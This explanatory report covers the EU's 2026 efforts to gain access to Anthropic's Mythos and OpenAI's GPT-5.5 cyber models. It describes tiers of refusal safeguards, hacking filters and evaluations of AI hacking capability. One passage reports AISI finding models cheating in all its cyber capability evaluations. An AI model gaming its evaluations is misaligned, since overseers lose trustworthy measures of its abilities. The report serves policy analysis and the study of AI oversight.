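# EU access to Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026

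## The two models, the EU bodies and the kinds of access

Claude Mythos Preview is an AI model that the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026. Because the model is skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, none of which were EU bodies. On 11 May, a spokesperson for the European Commission, the EU's executive, said that the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times but had not yet discussed access to the company's models, according to Reuters' *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, was offering European bodies its latest models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant for security teams. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5, a later model in the Mythos line, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency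 tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

Press coverage of those months is confusing because reporters often did not distinguish GPT-5.5 from GPT-5.5-Cyber, and nearly everyone used "access" for very different arrangements, from a meeting with company staff to a working login.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

Most large programs contain mistakes. A mistake that lets an outsider do things the program's makers never meant to allow is called a vulnerability. According to the software company Red Hat, an attacker who misuses one may be able to read private data, alter it or knock the system out. *Information Security*, a set of course notes from Brooklyn College, defines an exploit as a tool, often a piece of software, for misusing a vulnerability, and a patch as a change that removes or reduces the vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's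 developers do not know about. It is especially valuable to an attacker because the developers cannot have written a patch for it.

Attackers and defenders both start by reading code, finding a mistake and working out whether it could cause damage. The attacker then keeps the flaw secret and uses it, while the defender reports it to the developers so they can fix it. Defenders also routinely write exploits, both to prove that a flaw is real and to test whether the patch works. This overlap makes it hard to build a model that helps defenders and is useless to attackers. A company can limit who uses the model or filter what it will do for them, and Anthropic and OpenAI each do some of both.

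Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the programme that lets selected organisations use Mythos for defence, reports that Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security that runs firewalls and other critical infrastructure. Anyone able to connect to an OpenBSD machine could have crashed it remotely. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, it combined several vulnerabilities so that an ordinary user could take complete control of the machine. Anthropic counted thousands of zero-days, nearly all of which the model found without human steering.

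### Which model is which

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to release the model to everyone. Anthropic attributes the model's hacking ability to its general strength in coding and reasoning.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April to paying users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, according to *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). Developers could build the model into their own software from the next day. Nextgov's *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was beginning to supply GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was released separately, to the US federal government and to defenders of critical systems. OpenAI opened the limited preview for vetted security teams on 7 May. When it made its European offer on 11 May, GPT-5.5 was generally available, while GPT-5.5-Cyber and Mythos Preview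 were restricted.

| Model | Release | Who could use it at release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Organisations that Anthropic selected |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | Paying ChatGPT and Codex users, then developers from 24 April |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 7 May 2026 (limited preview) | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | The general public |
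| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | Organisations that already had Mythos Preview |

OpenAI wrote in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and that it did not intend the first preview to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. A middle level, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber, gives verified defenders the ordinary model with fewer refusals on security work. OpenAI illustrated the three levels with a flaw that was already public. Ordinary GPT-5.5 would not write an exploit for it. The trusted-access level wrote one but declined to run it against a live target on the internet. GPT-5.5-Cyber built the live attack and tried it on a test machine.

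The May reports of OpenAI's offer did not consistently distinguish GPT-5.5 from GPT-5.5-Cyber. *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (Agence Europe, 2026) named only GPT-5.5, while *OpenAI is offering Europe access to its cybersecurity AI model* (Tolomia, 2026) named only GPT-5.5-Cyber. The offer covered both, according to *OpenAI plans to give EU access to latest ChatGPT model* (Newman and Figueiredo, 2026). *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* (LaCasse) mistakenly described "ChatGPT 5.5" as a release to a limited number of entities, which fits only the Cyber variant. The distinction matters for judging the offer because a European official with a paid ChatGPT account could presumably use GPT-5.5 already, whereas the EU could not simply buy the version with fewer refusals.

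Mythos 5 followed on 9 June, according to *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic describes it as the same underlying model as Fable 5, which it released to the public that day. Fable 5 has filters that detect risky requests, including those about hacking, and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic lifted the hacking filters in Mythos 5.

### Who does what in the EU

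The Commission proposes EU laws and oversees how companies and governments apply many of them. Its AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, and gained enforcement powers over them on 2 August 2026. DG Connect, the Commission department for digital policy, has a directorate for cybersecurity.

ENISA, a separate agency, advises, publishes guidance and helps the member states. In an interview with TechNadu, it described its role as supporting the competent national authorities. It does not enforce the AI Act and cannot order Anthropic or OpenAI to do anything under it. National cyber authorities oversee security in sectors that attackers would target, such as energy, transport, health and banking, under national laws that implement the EU's NIS2 directive. The hospitals, banks and grid operators in those sectors have to install security patches themselves.

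These bodies had different reasons to want a model. Tolomia quoted the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, as saying that access would let the Commission "follow deployment of the model very closely, and address security concerns". That covers both supervision and defence, and Regnier had not settled which would come first. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* listed ENISA, the AI Office and DG Connect as possible recipients of OpenAI's models, with no decision between them.

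The AI Office was interested in supervision. Its director, Lucilla Sioli, told a European Parliament committee on 6 May that talks with Anthropic had not yielded access to Mythos, and referred to the commitments Anthropic had made by signing the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models. LaCasse reported that people in cybersecurity at the same hearing sounded less worried about Mythos itself. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, said that companies were already patching their own flaws with less sophisticated models. Despina Spanou of DG Connect confirmed that the Commission was still pushing for access to Mythos, but wanted attention on basic security measures and on all the models to come. National authorities appear in the May coverage mostly as intended recipients of access. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI,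 said the company had begun contacting member states so that their institutions and utilities could defend themselves.

### Four things called access

The most limited form of access is briefings and documents. Company staff explain what a model can do, share test results and answer questions, but the authority does not use the model itself. Commission officials were due in San Francisco on 28 May to learn more about Mythos's capabilities, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). They also planned to go beyond briefings and ask Anthropic to make the model available to the EU. An authority that has only briefings has to take most of the company's answers on trust.

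Evaluation access lets an authority or an outside tester use the model to measure what it can do and how risky it is. By May, for example, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, had run both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 through a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, as Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported. The tests gave AISI its own measurements, but they did not themselves make any British hospital or bank safer, because evaluators test the model on practice targets.

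An organisation with defensive access uses the model to find and fix flaws in its own systems. The American bank JPMorganChase, a launch partner of Project Glasswing, has Mythos for this purpose. A bank with this access learns a lot about its own software but has no particular reason to study how dangerous the model would be if others used it.

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in July, reflects this difference by proposing two separate facilities. One, due in 2027, is to evaluate models for serious risks and support the AI Office's regulatory work. The other is a secure platform, due by the end of 2026, where ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, will let organisations try out models on defensive tasks. The Commission states that the platform is not meant to check whether models comply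 with the AI Act.

An organisation can also receive findings without access to the model. Anthropic reported the OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws to the programs' maintainers, who patched them. Every European organisation that installs the patches benefits, even if it has never used Mythos, but someone else chooses which software to search. For many flaws that were still unpatched, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the details that will let the company prove later that it had them on that date. The hash does not reveal the details, so defenders cannot use it to protect their systems.

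### Questions that decide whether access exists

An announcement that an authority "has access" leaves most of this unclear. The answers to six questions settle it, and the news from September shows why each question is needed.

- Who holds it? A login at ENISA does nothing by itself for the AI Office, which supervises the model's maker, or for a power company with old software to check.
- For which version? ENISA received Mythos 5 but not the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. From OpenAI it had by then received GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra, as Newman (2026), in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, reported, so both companies had moved past the models at issue in May.
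- With which safeguards? In Anthropic's own tests the filters on Fable 5 stopped it from making any progress on hacking tasks, although it is the same underlying model as Mythos 5. A tester who had only Fable 5 would learn how well the filters work and very little about what the model could do if they failed. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* pointed out that neither Anthropic nor the Commission had said which configuration ENISA was using.
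- For what purpose? ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence, Techzine reported. Terms like that may not stretch to measuring the model's risks on behalf of a regulator.
- Since when? Anthropic had offered ENISA access by the start of June, but the two sides still had to agree on secure terms, as Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* made clear. One open point was how far the company's own access to EU systems would reach, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. Counting from the offer, the wait until the Commission confirmed that testing had begun was a little over three months. Counting from the April announcement of Mythos Preview, it was five.
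- Who can withdraw it? In June Anthropic had to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 worldwide, because a US government directive barred all foreign nationals from using them. Washington lifted the restriction on 30 June, and even then, Techzine reported, Mythos 5 came back only for approved American organisations. ENISA's use of the model therefore depends on the US government as well as on Anthropic.

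## What the EU asked for and was offered in May 2026

By 20 May no EU body had access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had not offered it to any of them, and no official had said publicly that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI had made an offer, but the Commission had not decided which of its bodies would take it up.

Most of what is known about these weeks comes from on-the-record statements by EU officials and OpenAI. Accounts of what finance ministers told each other on 4 May come from Bloomberg's anonymous sources. Anthropic has said very little publicly about this period.

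| Date in 2026 | Event | Who it is known from |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April | Commission officials meet Anthropic about Mythos | Commission spokesperson |
| 4 May | Euro-area finance ministers discuss Mythos | Named ministers, and anonymous participants for the closed session |
| 6 May | A European Parliament committee debates Mythos without Anthropic | Public hearing |
| 11 May | OpenAI makes its offer, and the Commission describes its talks with both companies | OpenAI and Commission spokesperson |
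| 12 May | OpenAI names five European companies in its access programme | OpenAI |
| May, day not reported | 30 members of the European Parliament ask for ENISA to get access | Press account of their letter |
| 19 May | The full Parliament debates cybersecurity and AI | Public debate |

### From questions about risk to calls for access

The Commission began by asking for information. Its officials met Anthropic on 15 April, eight days after the company announced Mythos Preview, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*, which drew on AFP and Reuters. Thomas Regnier, the Commission spokesperson, told reporters that the EU needed to know about the model's risks and that Anthropic had supplied "certain information". He later said that the voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic had signed, requires a company to assess and reduce risks from a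 service "that may or may not be offered in Europe". On that reading, the Commission could ask about Mythos even though no European customer could buy it.

Other people in Europe wanted access to the model itself. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, urged the EU to demand it, according to The Next Web's *Europe’s finance ministers are about to discuss an AI model*. AFP reported in April that Anthropic had offered early access to about 40 large technology companies, all of them American. Anthropic was also reportedly ready to offer Mythos to British banks, so Britain looked likely to get better access than the EU.

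The Eurogroup, made up of eurozone finance ministers, discussed the subject in Brussels on 4 May. Spain's economy minister, Carlos Cuerpo, told reporters beforehand that Europe had to "ensure our companies have access to these models", according to Bloomberg's *Euro finance chiefs want Mythos access to prepare defences* (2026). He thought Mythos and similar models might find weaknesses in virtually all institutions, not only banks, and wanted Europe to consider using laws such as the AI Act. Luis de Guindos, vice-president of the European Central Bank, separately told a parliamentary committee that Europe should protect its payment systems before anyone could exploit flaws Mythos might expose.

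The only accounts of the closed session come from anonymous sources. They told Bloomberg that Cuerpo repeated his argument about legislation and that ministers asked for more reliable information, because officials were judging the danger from rumours. The Eurogroup's president, Kyriakos Pierrakakis, said publicly afterwards that Europe did not have "the luxury of not trying to establish channels of communication with the US", according to Bloomberg's *EU in talks with Anthropic to get banks tested for Mythos flaws* (2026). His remark suggests that he did not see the matter as one for Anthropic alone. The White House opposed giving Mythos to more organisations.

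Valdis Dombrovskis, the EU's economy commissioner, gave the fullest official account of the talks up to that point. He said after the meeting that Anthropic had briefed the Commission on the model's hacking capabilities and risks, and that the Commission was working out what these meant for EU policy and law. According to Denuit in *European Commission is in contact with American artificial intelligence company Anthropic*, he also said the talks had covered possible "cyber-resilience" tests for European companies, especially banks, which would be closer to access than a briefing. In the remarks Bloomberg quoted, Dombrovskis presented such testing as something he wanted for companies and did not describe any terms.

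Dombrovskis also did not explain what the tests would involve. Banks might have run Mythos themselves, or only received a list of flaws from Anthropic or one of its partners. This ambiguity may be part of the reason the Commission's spokesperson appeared to contradict him a week later.

### The hearing Anthropic missed and the MEPs' letter

On 6 May the European Parliament's committee on the internal market and consumer protection debated the cybersecurity risks of models like Mythos. Anthropic did not attend, citing the "short notice" of the invitation, according to Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow*. The press accounts do not give the date of the invitation, so it is hard to judge whether the excuse was fair. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European Parliament (MEP), called the absence "extremely worrying". Agence Europe's *MEPs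 warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* reported that two of the Parliament's political groups, the liberal Renew Europe and The Left, regretted what they saw as a refusal to take part.

That is the only time in these weeks that Anthropic is known to have turned down an EU institution, and it declined a public debate, not a request for the model.

Lucilla Sioli, head of the AI Office, told the committee that her office's analysis had found "significant capabilities" in Mythos, LaCasse reported. She linked the jump in hacking skill to gains in the model's other abilities and expected further models to make the same jump. The AI Office did not have the model, so she was presumably relying on what Anthropic had published or told the Commission, along with any outside testing.

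The MEPs mostly asked whether the EU could defend itself. Anna Stürgkh, an Austrian member of Renew Europe, warned of large-scale attacks on hospitals and banks. Leila Chaibi, a French member of The Left, doubted that EU rules could deal with open-source models that developers in China or elsewhere might produce within six to twelve months. If she was right about the timing, a deal with Anthropic would address only part of the problem, because anyone can download an open-source model.

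Hans de Vries also spoke. Agence Europe identifies him as ENISA's director of operations and cybersecurity, whereas LaCasse describes him as a former member of the agency's management board. He expected hard times for organisations with old systems but thought that models like Mythos could help businesses fix their flaws. He suggested that the EU build the lessons of the case into laws it was already revising.

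In May, 30 MEPs from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of technology policy. They warned that the EU's cybersecurity rules were not ready for a new generation of AI hacking tools and called for ENISA to get access, according to The Next Web. The signatories were a small share of the parliament's roughly 720 members, but support from six groups suggests that the concern was not limited to one party.

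The MEPs and the finance ministers asked for different things. Cuerpo wanted companies to have the models so they could protect themselves, while the MEPs wanted access for an EU agency, which would not by itself have given a Spanish bank access.

### What the Commission said on 11 May

Regnier took questions about both companies at the Commission's daily press briefing on 11 May. Landauro reported for Reuters that the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times and that the two sides had not discussed possible access to its models. The statement that they had not discussed access is Landauro's paraphrase. In the remarks that Landauro quotes, which are less definite, the Commission had "good exchanges" with Anthropic but was "not at a stage where we can speculate on potential access or not". Regnier contrasted this with OpenAI, which was "proactively offering" its model.

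Tolomia, drawing partly on CNBC, reported that he made the same contrast, saying the talks with Anthropic were "not yet at the same stage" as the solution OpenAI had offered. Agence Europe reported that he thought it would be "ideal" for the Commission to get Mythos as well.

According to The Decoder, a Bloomberg journalist asked Regnier whether the Commission had actually requested access to Mythos. He avoided the question, replying only that the outcome with OpenAI would be ideal for the talks with Anthropic too. However, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that Regnier said at the same briefing that the Commission had tried for weeks to gain access. Both accounts paraphrase Regnier. Five days before the briefing, Despina Spanou of DG Connect had said that the Commission was still pushing for the model, and Dombrovskis had described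 talks about testing for companies.

These statements conflict if "no discussions on possible access" means that nobody had ever raised the subject. Regnier did not explain, but the most likely reading is that officials had made it clear they wanted Mythos without having begun to negotiate who would use it, where and on what terms. Bloomberg's reporting gives this some support, because on 28 May its anonymous sources still described a request for the model as something officials were planning to make. Different parts of the Commission may also have had different conversations, with Dombrovskis interested in banks and the AI Office in supervision.

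### Did Anthropic deny the EU access?

Several headlines in May implied that Anthropic had refused to give the EU access to Mythos. "Denies" is the hardest wording to defend, because a denial needs a request and a negative answer. *Locked Out of Claude Mythos, EU Turns to ChatGPT 5.5* (Chandler, 2026) uses the headline "Anthropic Denies EU Access to Claude Mythos", but it opens by stating that Anthropic "is yet to provide" access and does not report a refusal. Neither does the business magazine Raconteur, which reported that meetings between the company and EU officials had included no direct talks on access for European entities.

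The phrase "shuts out" in the headline of Schaefer's article describes the effect of Anthropic's decision more fairly than the decision itself. Large American banks could search their software with Mythos, and EU authorities could not. But the phrase misrepresents the decision, because Anthropic had kept the model from nearly everyone and picked a limited number of exceptions, most of them American. Schaefer also wrote that the decision came "mere days after" OpenAI shared its model with EU authorities, although Anthropic had announced its restrictions on 7 April, more than a month before OpenAI's European offer.

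The word "withholds" would be accurate because Anthropic had the model and did not supply it to the EU. It leaves open whether the reason was caution, capacity or pressure from Washington. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of Renew Europe, told Schaefer that if Washington were limiting the EU's access, this would raise a fundamental question about European sovereignty, but she did not claim to know whether it was doing so.

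No official, named or anonymous, reported that Anthropic said no, but it may have done so in private. The meetings were closed, the published accounts come from the EU's side, and a Commission hoping to get the model later had little reason to announce a refusal.

Coverage of OpenAI made the opposite error, treating an offer of access as access already given. Tech Brew's *AI access becomes diplomatic currency* said the EU had "just secured access" to the company's new cyber model. Schaefer wrote that OpenAI had already shared it with EU authorities. Raconteur went furthest, inferring that European institutions could now protect themselves as well as they could have with Mythos. On the day of the offer, however, Agence Europe wrote of "potential access", and Regnier said, "One step at a time. We are in discussions with the company".

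One of the two companies had made an offer that the Commission had yet to take up, and the other had made no offer. The headlines alone gave the impression that the first had agreed and the second had refused.

### OpenAI's EU Cyber Action Plan

OpenAI made its offer in a letter to the Commission and the member states from George Osborne, who runs OpenAI for Countries, its programme for working with governments. The company released parts of the letter on 11 May. Landauro reported that Osborne wrote that the EU Cyber Action Plan would involve "democratizing access to the defensive tools" that trusted organisations could use for shared security. In a further statement, Osborne said AI companies "shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety".

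According to Tolomia, OpenAI said that it would extend GPT-5.5-Cyber to businesses, governments, cybersecurity authorities and EU bodies such as the AI Office. Newman and Figueiredo reported that it planned to give the AI Office both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI had therefore named the AI Office as a recipient before the Commission had chosen one. Croft (2026) reported in *OpenAI offers EU early access to its cyber security model* that ENISA had confirmed that OpenAI had been in touch with it too. The plan also included security briefings by OpenAI's engineers.

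Osborne told Politico that the plan was meant to defend Europe's institutions and infrastructure, but Regnier also wanted to monitor how OpenAI deployed the model. OpenAI's public description of the plan did not cover what kinds of tests the AI Office would be allowed to run.

OpenAI was already running Trusted Access for Cyber for verified organisations in fields such as finance, telecoms, energy and public services. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* sets out some of the conditions. Safeguards still block credential theft, the deployment of malicious software, attacks on other people's systems, and techniques for hiding in a hacked network or keeping a way back into it. Users need logins that resist phishing. From 1 June, individuals using the most capable and permissive models had to switch on Advanced Account Security, a stricter account setting. Organisations could instead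 attest that their own staff login systems resisted phishing.

Approved organisations had mostly used these models on systems that they owned or had permission to test, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Rules limiting use to such systems suit a bank, which has its own software to check, but may suit a regulator less well. An evaluator testing whether a model can steal passwords and hide in a network has to let it try on a practice target, and a block on those activities could hinder that test. OpenAI did not say whether the AI Office would have the same safeguards as a company or fewer.

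Attackers would have reason to steal a login to a model that refuses few requests, and Politico asked Regnier how the Commission would protect one. The Decoder reported that he said the Commission would take the necessary precautions but gave no details.

Neither OpenAI nor the Commission published terms on how long access would last or who could end it. The offer was voluntary, and the Commission had no legal power to demand access until August, so OpenAI could presumably have withdrawn the offer in May without breaching the AI Act.

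### The companies that got access first

Companies appear to have moved faster than EU institutions. On 12 May OpenAI said that it was giving its latest models, including GPT-5.5-Cyber, to dozens of European companies, as Sandle (2026), in *OpenAI gives European companies access to its latest models to bolster resilience*, reported for Reuters. It named five:

- Deutsche Telekom, the German telecoms company
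- BBVA, a Spanish bank
- Telefónica, the Spanish telecoms company
- Sophos, a British security firm
- Scalable Capital, a German financial services firm

Raconteur listed the same five as companies that had already accessed GPT-5.5. The names come from OpenAI, which did not specify which firm had which model. The reports do not quote any of the five on what they had found or fixed. Ordinary GPT-5.5 was already on sale, so the news was the access to versions with fewer refusals.

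Still, this was close to what Cuerpo had asked for eight days earlier, when he wanted European companies to be able to use the new models to protect themselves. Two of Spain's largest companies were now on a list of those that could, though with OpenAI's model rather than Anthropic's.

### When EU bodies started using OpenAI's models

Neither OpenAI nor the Commission appears to have published when an EU body first used GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.5-Cyber. The first sign of a formal arrangement came in June, when OpenAI said it had Trusted Access partnerships with several countries and with EU institutions including ENISA, according to SecurityBrief UK, a trade news site. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 22 June that OpenAI had signed these partnerships "over the past month". If that is right, the EU agreements date from late May or June, and articles that said the EU had access in mid-May were at least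 a week or two early.

A signed partnership does not show that anyone had logged in. Axios reported that OpenAI released a more capable version of its cyber model on 22 June, so an ENISA analyst who started after that date may never have used the version offered in May. At the end of July, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) described work with EU and national cyber agencies since early May "to equip them with the most advanced cyber models", but again did not specify which agency had which model or when.

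The evidence is firmer for September, when a Commission spokesperson confirmed that ENISA was testing GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had released that model on 3 September, and ENISA had it within about a week, according to The Next Web. The arrangement with OpenAI was clearly working by then, but it is still unclear whether any EU body had used it to examine GPT-5.5 over the summer.

### Parliament after the offer

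In a plenary debate on cybersecurity on 19 May, after OpenAI's offer, speakers from the European Parliament's main groups still complained about dependence on foreign companies. Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives* listed both GPT-5.5 and Mythos as examples. Markéta Gregorová, a Czech Green, wanted the EU to use its market power, regulation and intelligence capabilities to get Mythos "at any cost and as quickly as possible". Aura Salla, a Finnish conservative, wanted Europe to deal with American technology companies only on a reciprocal basis. Others wanted to fund European developers such as the French company Mistral AI. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch liberal, thought Europe had "a few months at most" to build its own systems and proposed turning ENISA into a task force for AI cybersecurity.

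Virkkunen agreed that the new models made sophisticated attacks easier and said that more of them would come from other parts of the world. She said existing EU law provided the legal framework and tools to respond, as long as governments fully implemented it. She promised a list of actions within weeks and said the Commission would work on them with "partners who share the same values". Agence Europe's account of her speech includes no commitment to obtain Mythos.

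## Whether GPT-5.5 could stand in for Mythos

In May, the EU had an offer only from OpenAI. How much it lost as a result depended on whether OpenAI's models could do the same work as Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 probably came close at finding flaws in an organisation's own software, but it seems to have been weaker at building exploits. A regulator also could not learn how risky Mythos was by testing GPT-5.5.

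The case for treating the two models as equals rested largely on a single comparison by AISI, the British government's testing body, in which GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%.

### How AISI tested the models

AISI measures hacking ability with short, self-contained challenges and with longer attacks on simulated networks. In the short challenges, known as capture the flag, testers hide a piece of text behind a security weakness. The model passes if it exploits the weakness and retrieves the text.

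AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes four levels of difficulty for cyber challenges. Someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst, could typically solve the easiest. Apprentice challenges call for roughly one to three years of security experience, practitioner challenges for three to ten, and expert challenges for more than ten. The full set had 95 challenges when AISI tested GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, and two security firms, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular, helped build the harder ones.

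AISI also limits how many tokens (short chunks of text) a model can read and write in each attempt. For Mythos Preview, the limit was 2.5 million tokens on the two easier levels and 50 million on the two harder ones, and AISI averaged five attempts at each challenge, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The limits affect the scores. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models solved about 8% of the challenges only when they could use at least 10 million tokens.

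GPT-5.5 scored 100% on the lower-difficulty challenges in AISI's pre-release tests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Those challenges no longer distinguish between the best models, so any comparison with Mythos on this type of test depends on the expert challenges.

### A gap of 2.8 points

The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 71.4% of its attempts at the expert challenges and Mythos Preview in 68.6%. The older GPT-5.4 succeeded in 52.4%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in 48.6%. AISI thought GPT-5.5 might be the strongest model it had tested, but its lead over Mythos was within the margin of error.

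That margin of error is wide. OpenAI's system card includes AISI's result for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 66.7%, plus or minus 15.9 points. If the margin on the later score is similar, GPT-5.5's true success rate on challenges like these could be from about 56% to 87%. The margin for Mythos should be about as wide.

The later comparison used so few expert challenges that chance could easily explain the gap between the models. Its percentages all fit a set of 21 challenges with five attempts at each, or 105 attempts per model. If this reconstruction is right, GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times and Mythos 72. If both models really had a 70% success rate and every attempt were independent, chance alone would separate them by three or more successes in about seven comparisons out of ten.

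Even this calculation understates the uncertainty, because the attempts are not independent. A model that solves a challenge once will probably solve it again, and one that lacks the necessary skill may fail all five times. With 105 independent attempts, the usual 95% margin on GPT-5.5's pre-release score would have been about 9 points, well below the 15.9 that AISI gave. Comparing the models challenge by challenge would be more precise, but the average scores are not enough to do that.

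Each model's score also changed by more than the 2.8-point gap between them. GPT-5.5 went from 66.7% before release to 71.4%. AISI first published a score of 73% for Mythos, but gave it 68.6% in the later comparison, so which model ranks first depends on which of AISI's figures are used. It is unclear whether AISI had run Mythos again or changed the set of challenges.

One pre-release figure favours GPT-5.5 more clearly. The model solved 90.5% of the expert challenges at least once in five attempts, the highest share AISI had recorded, though this figure also has a large margin of error, at 12.9 points. A defender who can run a model several times may care more about this result than about the average.

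### The simulated network attack

The longer test, which AISI calls "The Last Ones", is an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a connection to the network but no passwords, and must complete 32 steps to reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

| Version tested | When the result appeared | Attempts that completed all 32 steps |
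|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, before release | April 2026 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | End of April 2026 | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and GPT-5.5 was the second. In the April results, both averaged about 22 completed steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time of the Mythos test, averaged 16.

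The simulated network was an easier target than most real ones. It had no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and models were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The attacker started inside the network, and the builders had deliberately left a route to the database. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. It reached a similar conclusion about GPT-5.5.

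All of these scores also warrant caution because AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It is unclear how much this affected the April and May results.

The May figures come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, for which AISI had received a newer version of Mythos Preview. This version finished the company network six times. It also completed a second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. No model had completed that simulation before. Ten attempts are still very few. If two equally able models each finished a little under half the time, about one comparison in four would show a gap of three or more completions, as there was between Mythos and GPT-5.5 on the company network. But Mythos was now ahead in both simulations.

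### Where Mythos was ahead

In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, the research group Epoch AI reported that some early testing used an older, weaker version of Mythos Preview than the one Project Glasswing's participants received on 7 April. The comparison that made headlines at the end of April therefore seems to have matched GPT-5.5 against a weaker Mythos than the one banks and technology companies in Glasswing already had.

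Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap a little, but Epoch AI considered Mythos much better at developing exploits.

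The first comparisons partly hid this lead because both models scored close to the maximum on several tests. Harder tests came later, such as ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and measures how far it gets towards a working exploit for each.

On other tests the difference was small. Irregular's CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can complete long attack tasks from start to finish. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of its runs, and OpenAI reported 26% for GPT-5.5. Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that results from different companies are comparable.

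GPT-5.5 was also weaker at building exploits than at finding flaws in OpenAI's own testing. In the most open-ended test, it searched widely used, well-protected software for days at a time and found credible leads, but it never produced a complete working exploit. It struggled mainly to judge which leads deserved more effort and to turn crashes into something an attacker could control.

Nearly all of Epoch AI's index measures how well models exploit software flaws, which is a separate skill from finding them. Epoch AI knew of no benchmark still hard enough to compare how well the best models find flaws in source code, so the evidence on that skill has to come from organisations that used Mythos on real software.

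### Counting the flaws that Mythos found

Anthropic itself counted the thousands of serious flaws it reported in April, and outsiders could check only those whose details it had published.

Counts like this can also come from different stages of finding and fixing flaws, and the early stages give the largest numbers. A model may flag thousands of suspected flaws. People then confirm some as real, some of the confirmed flaws get an entry in a public register, and developers release patches.

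Curl, one of the most heavily audited code libraries in the world, is a small example. According to Epoch AI, Mythos reported five flaws in it, of which one was real but low in severity and four were false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced problems than the AI tools the project had used before. But curl is an unusually hard case because other tools had already searched it thoroughly.

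To measure the wider effect, Epoch AI counted entries in the public register of software vulnerabilities (CVEs) for 21 notable organisations. High- and critical-severity entries were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. This evidence is better than a company's own tally because each entry is public, but the totals do not separate flaws that Mythos found from those that people or other tools found.

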